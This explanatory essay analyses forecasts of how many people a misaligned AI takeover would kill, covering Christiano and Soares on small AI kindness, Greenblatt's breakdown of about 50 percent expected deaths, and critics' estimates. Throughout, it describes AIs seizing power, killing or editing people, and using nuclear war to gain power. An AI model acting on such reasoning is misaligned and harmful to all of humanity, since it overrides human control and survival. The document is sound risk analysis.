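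Christiano seems right that even a crude respect for people's wishes would rule out killing them. Soares's objection is more convincing as a worry about what would happen to the survivors. Christiano's own 50 percent estimate rests less on AIs that care nothing for people than on AIs that would kill people to win a conflict, or would want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. A tiny kindness would do little to prevent either.

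### When other preferences reshape a weak one

*If Anyone Builds It* develops the objection about form by distinguishing partly humanlike values from the full set of human values held at a low weight. For example, an AI with every human value except a desire for novelty might make people repeat the same "best" day forever.

An AI that cares about something might still change it, because the AI also acts on its other values. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive.

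Even a very weak preference could lead an AI to edit people rather than keep them as they are. Suppose its concern for humans has a weight of one millionth, which is enough to secure the billionth of resources that people need. Editing people to be calmer and more agreeable satisfies this concern 99 percent as well as leaving them unchanged. Suppose the AI also has a second preference, with a weight of one ten-millionth, that is fully satisfied if people are calm and agreeable and not at all otherwise. Editing them loses a hundred-millionth on the first preference and gains a ten-millionth on the second. The AI therefore edits them, although the second preference has only a tenth of the weight of the first.

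The result changes if the concern for humans includes their wish to stay as they are. If edited people don't satisfy that concern at all, editing loses a millionth and still gains only a ten-millionth, so the AI leaves people alone. This is why Christiano and Soares both discussed at length whether an AI would care about people's own wishes or about something else that people happen to provide.

An AI could also have other preferences about people that are stronger than its kindness. One commenter observed that humans spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them. Someone who looked only at humans' small concern for animal welfare would badly misjudge how they treat chickens.

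### How Greenblatt reached 50 percent

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would kill about 50 percent of living people in expectation, and put human extinction at about 25 percent. He began with deaths from industrial expansion:

1. He gave an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because it cared or because other civilizations would reward it.
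2. He gave a 20 percent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing against rivals. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 percent, in which people are safe from the expansion.
3. He gave a 30 percent chance of a large motivation, above one part in a thousand, which would usually overcome those obstacles. This reduced the 20 percent to 15 percent, so the chance of safety rose to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent.
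4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which raised it a little further.

He ended with a 25 percent chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance of extinction. He then added two other causes.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | about 30 percent |
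| The AI wants to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4 percent | no separate figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5 percent | about 25 percent |

The chances of extinction add up to a little under 25 percent, which he rounded up to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expected about 35 percent of people to die. The overall expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

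The forecast in the takeover row depends on how dangerous humans would be to the AI. Greenblatt found the comparison to human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's population, moderately persuasive. Readers replied that coup leaders need people to govern and countries to trade with, while an AI may need neither. One reader feared that starting a nuclear war might be an AI's quickest route to power. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

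A tiny concern for humans offers them little protection at this stage. Suppose killing everyone would raise the AI's chance of keeping power by a tenth of a percentage point. Sparing them would then reduce the main value's expected utility by about a thousandth, a million times the billionth that sheltering them might use up later. A capable AI could watch people instead of killing them, but a weak one might not be able to. One commenter imagined an AI that could process 10¹⁶ tokens (fragments of words) in six months. If it used all of that capacity on surveillance, it could read only about five tokens per person per minute.

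Greenblatt also defined death and extinction broadly. He counted people as dead if the AI changed them into very different people without informed consent, or scanned them into computers when they would have objected even after reflection. Extinction meant that every human was dead within 300 years because of the takeover, though he expected most deaths in the first few years. In the discussion that followed, one reader expected an AI to store or upload people rather than keep their bodies alive, because aliens who might trade with the AI for human survival were unlikely to want exactly what living people want. Greenblatt thought that counting uploads without consent as deaths would make little difference to his numbers, because an AI trying to respect people's wishes could keep their bodies alive with only slightly more resources.

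### Revisions and lower estimates

In the comments on the notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity from roughly 25 percent to 35 percent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent and said much of the change came from uncertainty over what should count.

He also estimated the AI's two possible motives separately. The 35 percent mentioned earlier was for the AI caring about people in their own right. He gave 75 percent to the AI being motivated by rewards from other civilizations, provided it is interested in such deals and nobody pays it more to do something else. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one being present would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 percent, close to his original 85 percent. But he agreed that the motives are correlated,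 since evidence that humans wouldn't rescue other humans would count against both, so the true figure should be lower.

Some readers gave much lower estimates. One commenter on Redwood Research's site put the chance that the AI would have any of these motives at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the chance of a concern that came from training at only about 1 percent. The commenter argued that developers would have to solve most of alignment to give an AI a concern that really protected people, and that a takeover would then probably not happen. If one did happen, the commenter thought the leftover concern would probably produce crude simulated humans who praised the AI all day.

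That argument relies on a takeover being evidence about the AI's values. The post *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover* makes the same point with a graph. Its writer expects AIs to have better values than the average human but is very unsure, so the graph shows a wide spread of possible AI values. Only AIs at the bad end of that spread would seize power. Suppose 80 percent of possible AIs care strongly about people and would take over 5 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent don't care and would take over half the time. Then only about 29 percent of the AIs that take over would care about people.

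A takeover is much stronger evidence against a large concern for humans than against a tiny one. An AI that gave humans a weight of one half would have a good reason not to seize power from them, while one that gave them a weight of one millionth would have almost none. Greenblatt's estimate of 30 percent for a large motivation therefore looks more doubtful than his estimate for a small one.

The overall probability of death also depends on how likely a takeover is. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, wrote in 2026 that he put the probability of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent and mostly agreed with the notes about what would follow. Multiplying his estimate by the figures in the notes gives about a 9 percent chance that a takeover in that period causes human extinction, and an expected death toll of about 18 percent of people.

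### Almost everyone or almost nobody

A critic of Greenblatt's notes argued in 2026 that AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic's forecast below includes futures without a takeover.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept as if in a zoo | 29 percent |
| The AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people | 8 percent |
| The AI kills less than 1 percent | 63 percent |

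The main reason was that people would fight back desperately if an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans, and they would either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. The critic also compared society to a hospital system in a pandemic, which keeps deaths low until it fails, and then deaths rise steeply. Air accidents follow a similar pattern, in that most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

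These arguments make it less likely that an AI would kill billions and then leave the rest in peace. They are weaker against a case Greenblatt considered important, in which the AI is already too powerful for resistance to matter and moves people into shelters before the worst damage. The critic thought few AIs would fit this case, because the AI would have to care enough to build shelters but too little to avoid the damage. But an AI that puts a weight of one millionth on human survival fits it well, since it would give up a billionth of its resources for shelters and might give up nothing to protect the oceans.

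The critic calculated that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. The first two rows add up to 37 percent, and if outcomes in the second row kill half of humanity on average, the expected deaths are 33 percent of humanity, and 33/37 is about 89 percent. This calculation appears to assume that every takeover kills more than 1 percent of people. But a takeover in which the AI spared nearly everyone would belong in the third row. If such takeovers made up 10 of that row's 63 percentage points, the figure would fall to 33/47, or about 70 percent.

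The critic also doubted that a rogue AI would calculate what it would give up by keeping people alive. The critic argued that when present systems defy their users, they often seem confused or fall into a malicious persona. An AI like that might kill people by accident or on impulse, so their survival would depend partly on chance. That still wouldn't be a lottery in the sense used here, because the AI would not have set the odds to give humans their due.

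### What 50 percent expected deaths means

An expected share of deaths is an average over possible futures. Very different forecasts can have the same average, as the table shows.

| Forecast | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly half of people die | 50 percent | 0 |
| A 50 percent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| A 25 percent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise 35 percent do on average | about 51 percent | 25 percent |

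The last row is Greenblatt's forecast. Someone with no reason to expect better or worse luck than others has about an even chance of dying in each row. The outcomes are very different for humanity as a whole. If half of the present population survived, there would be about four billion people, enough to rebuild almost anything if the AI let them, while extinction would end human history.

Even the 35 percent in the last row is an average across futures in which the takeover kills almost no one and others in which it kills most people. If the 2026 critic is right, hardly any of those futures would have a death toll near 35 percent.

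The other half of the probability includes bad futures too. Christiano thought a 50 percent chance of killing everyone was practically as alarming as a 95 percent chance. A participant in the same debate worried that people would hear "50 percent" and imagine long, happy lives in the remaining cases, when survivors might be at the mercy of an AI with cruel or bizarre preferences about them. Greenblatt similarly warned that people who survived a takeover would still have lost power over their future. He didn't think people should act very differently if the expected deaths were 25 percent rather than 90 percent.

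### A sure sliver or a small chance of everything

Suppose one AI would certainly give humans a billionth of all resources, and another would give them a 1 percent chance of getting everything and kill them otherwise. People might disagree about which they would rather face. The choice is the same whether the 1 percent comes from a lottery or from our ignorance of the second AI's values.

Someone who mainly wants to live should choose the first AI. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the guaranteed billionth is worth 1 and the 1 percent chance of everything is worth 0.01. Someone whose values are linear in cosmic resources should choose the second AI, because the guaranteed billionth is then worth only 0.000000001, while the 1 percent chance is still worth 0.01, ten million times as much.

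Most people probably care both about survival and about filling the universe with good things. If a person gives survival a weight of 5 percent and the linear value 95 percent, the guaranteed billionth scores about 0.05 and the 1 percent chance of everything scores 0.01. The two options tie when survival's weight is almost exactly 1 percent, so a person would have to care very little about survival, relative to the linear value, to prefer the gamble.

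This difference explains some of the disagreement among forecasters about what matters. Soares said he hadn't thought much about whether humans would end up dead or in an alien zoo, because either way they would lose nearly all of the universe. If Anyone Builds It likewise calls confining humans to a billionth of the universe a "cosmic-scale tragedy". Another participant in the 2023 debate objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares suspected they would change their minds on reflection, but it is not clear why a parent should.

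Whether the guaranteed share is the better choice also depends on what life there would be like. Some people would rather die than have an AI scan their brains or keep them in a zoo, and one commenter thought death might be better than whatever a misaligned AI decided to do with humanity. If a good life counts as 1, death as 0 and a terrible life as −1, the guaranteed billionth is better than a 1 percent chance of everything as long as the risk of a terrible life is below 49.5 percent. If a terrible life counts as −10, the risk has to be below 9 percent.
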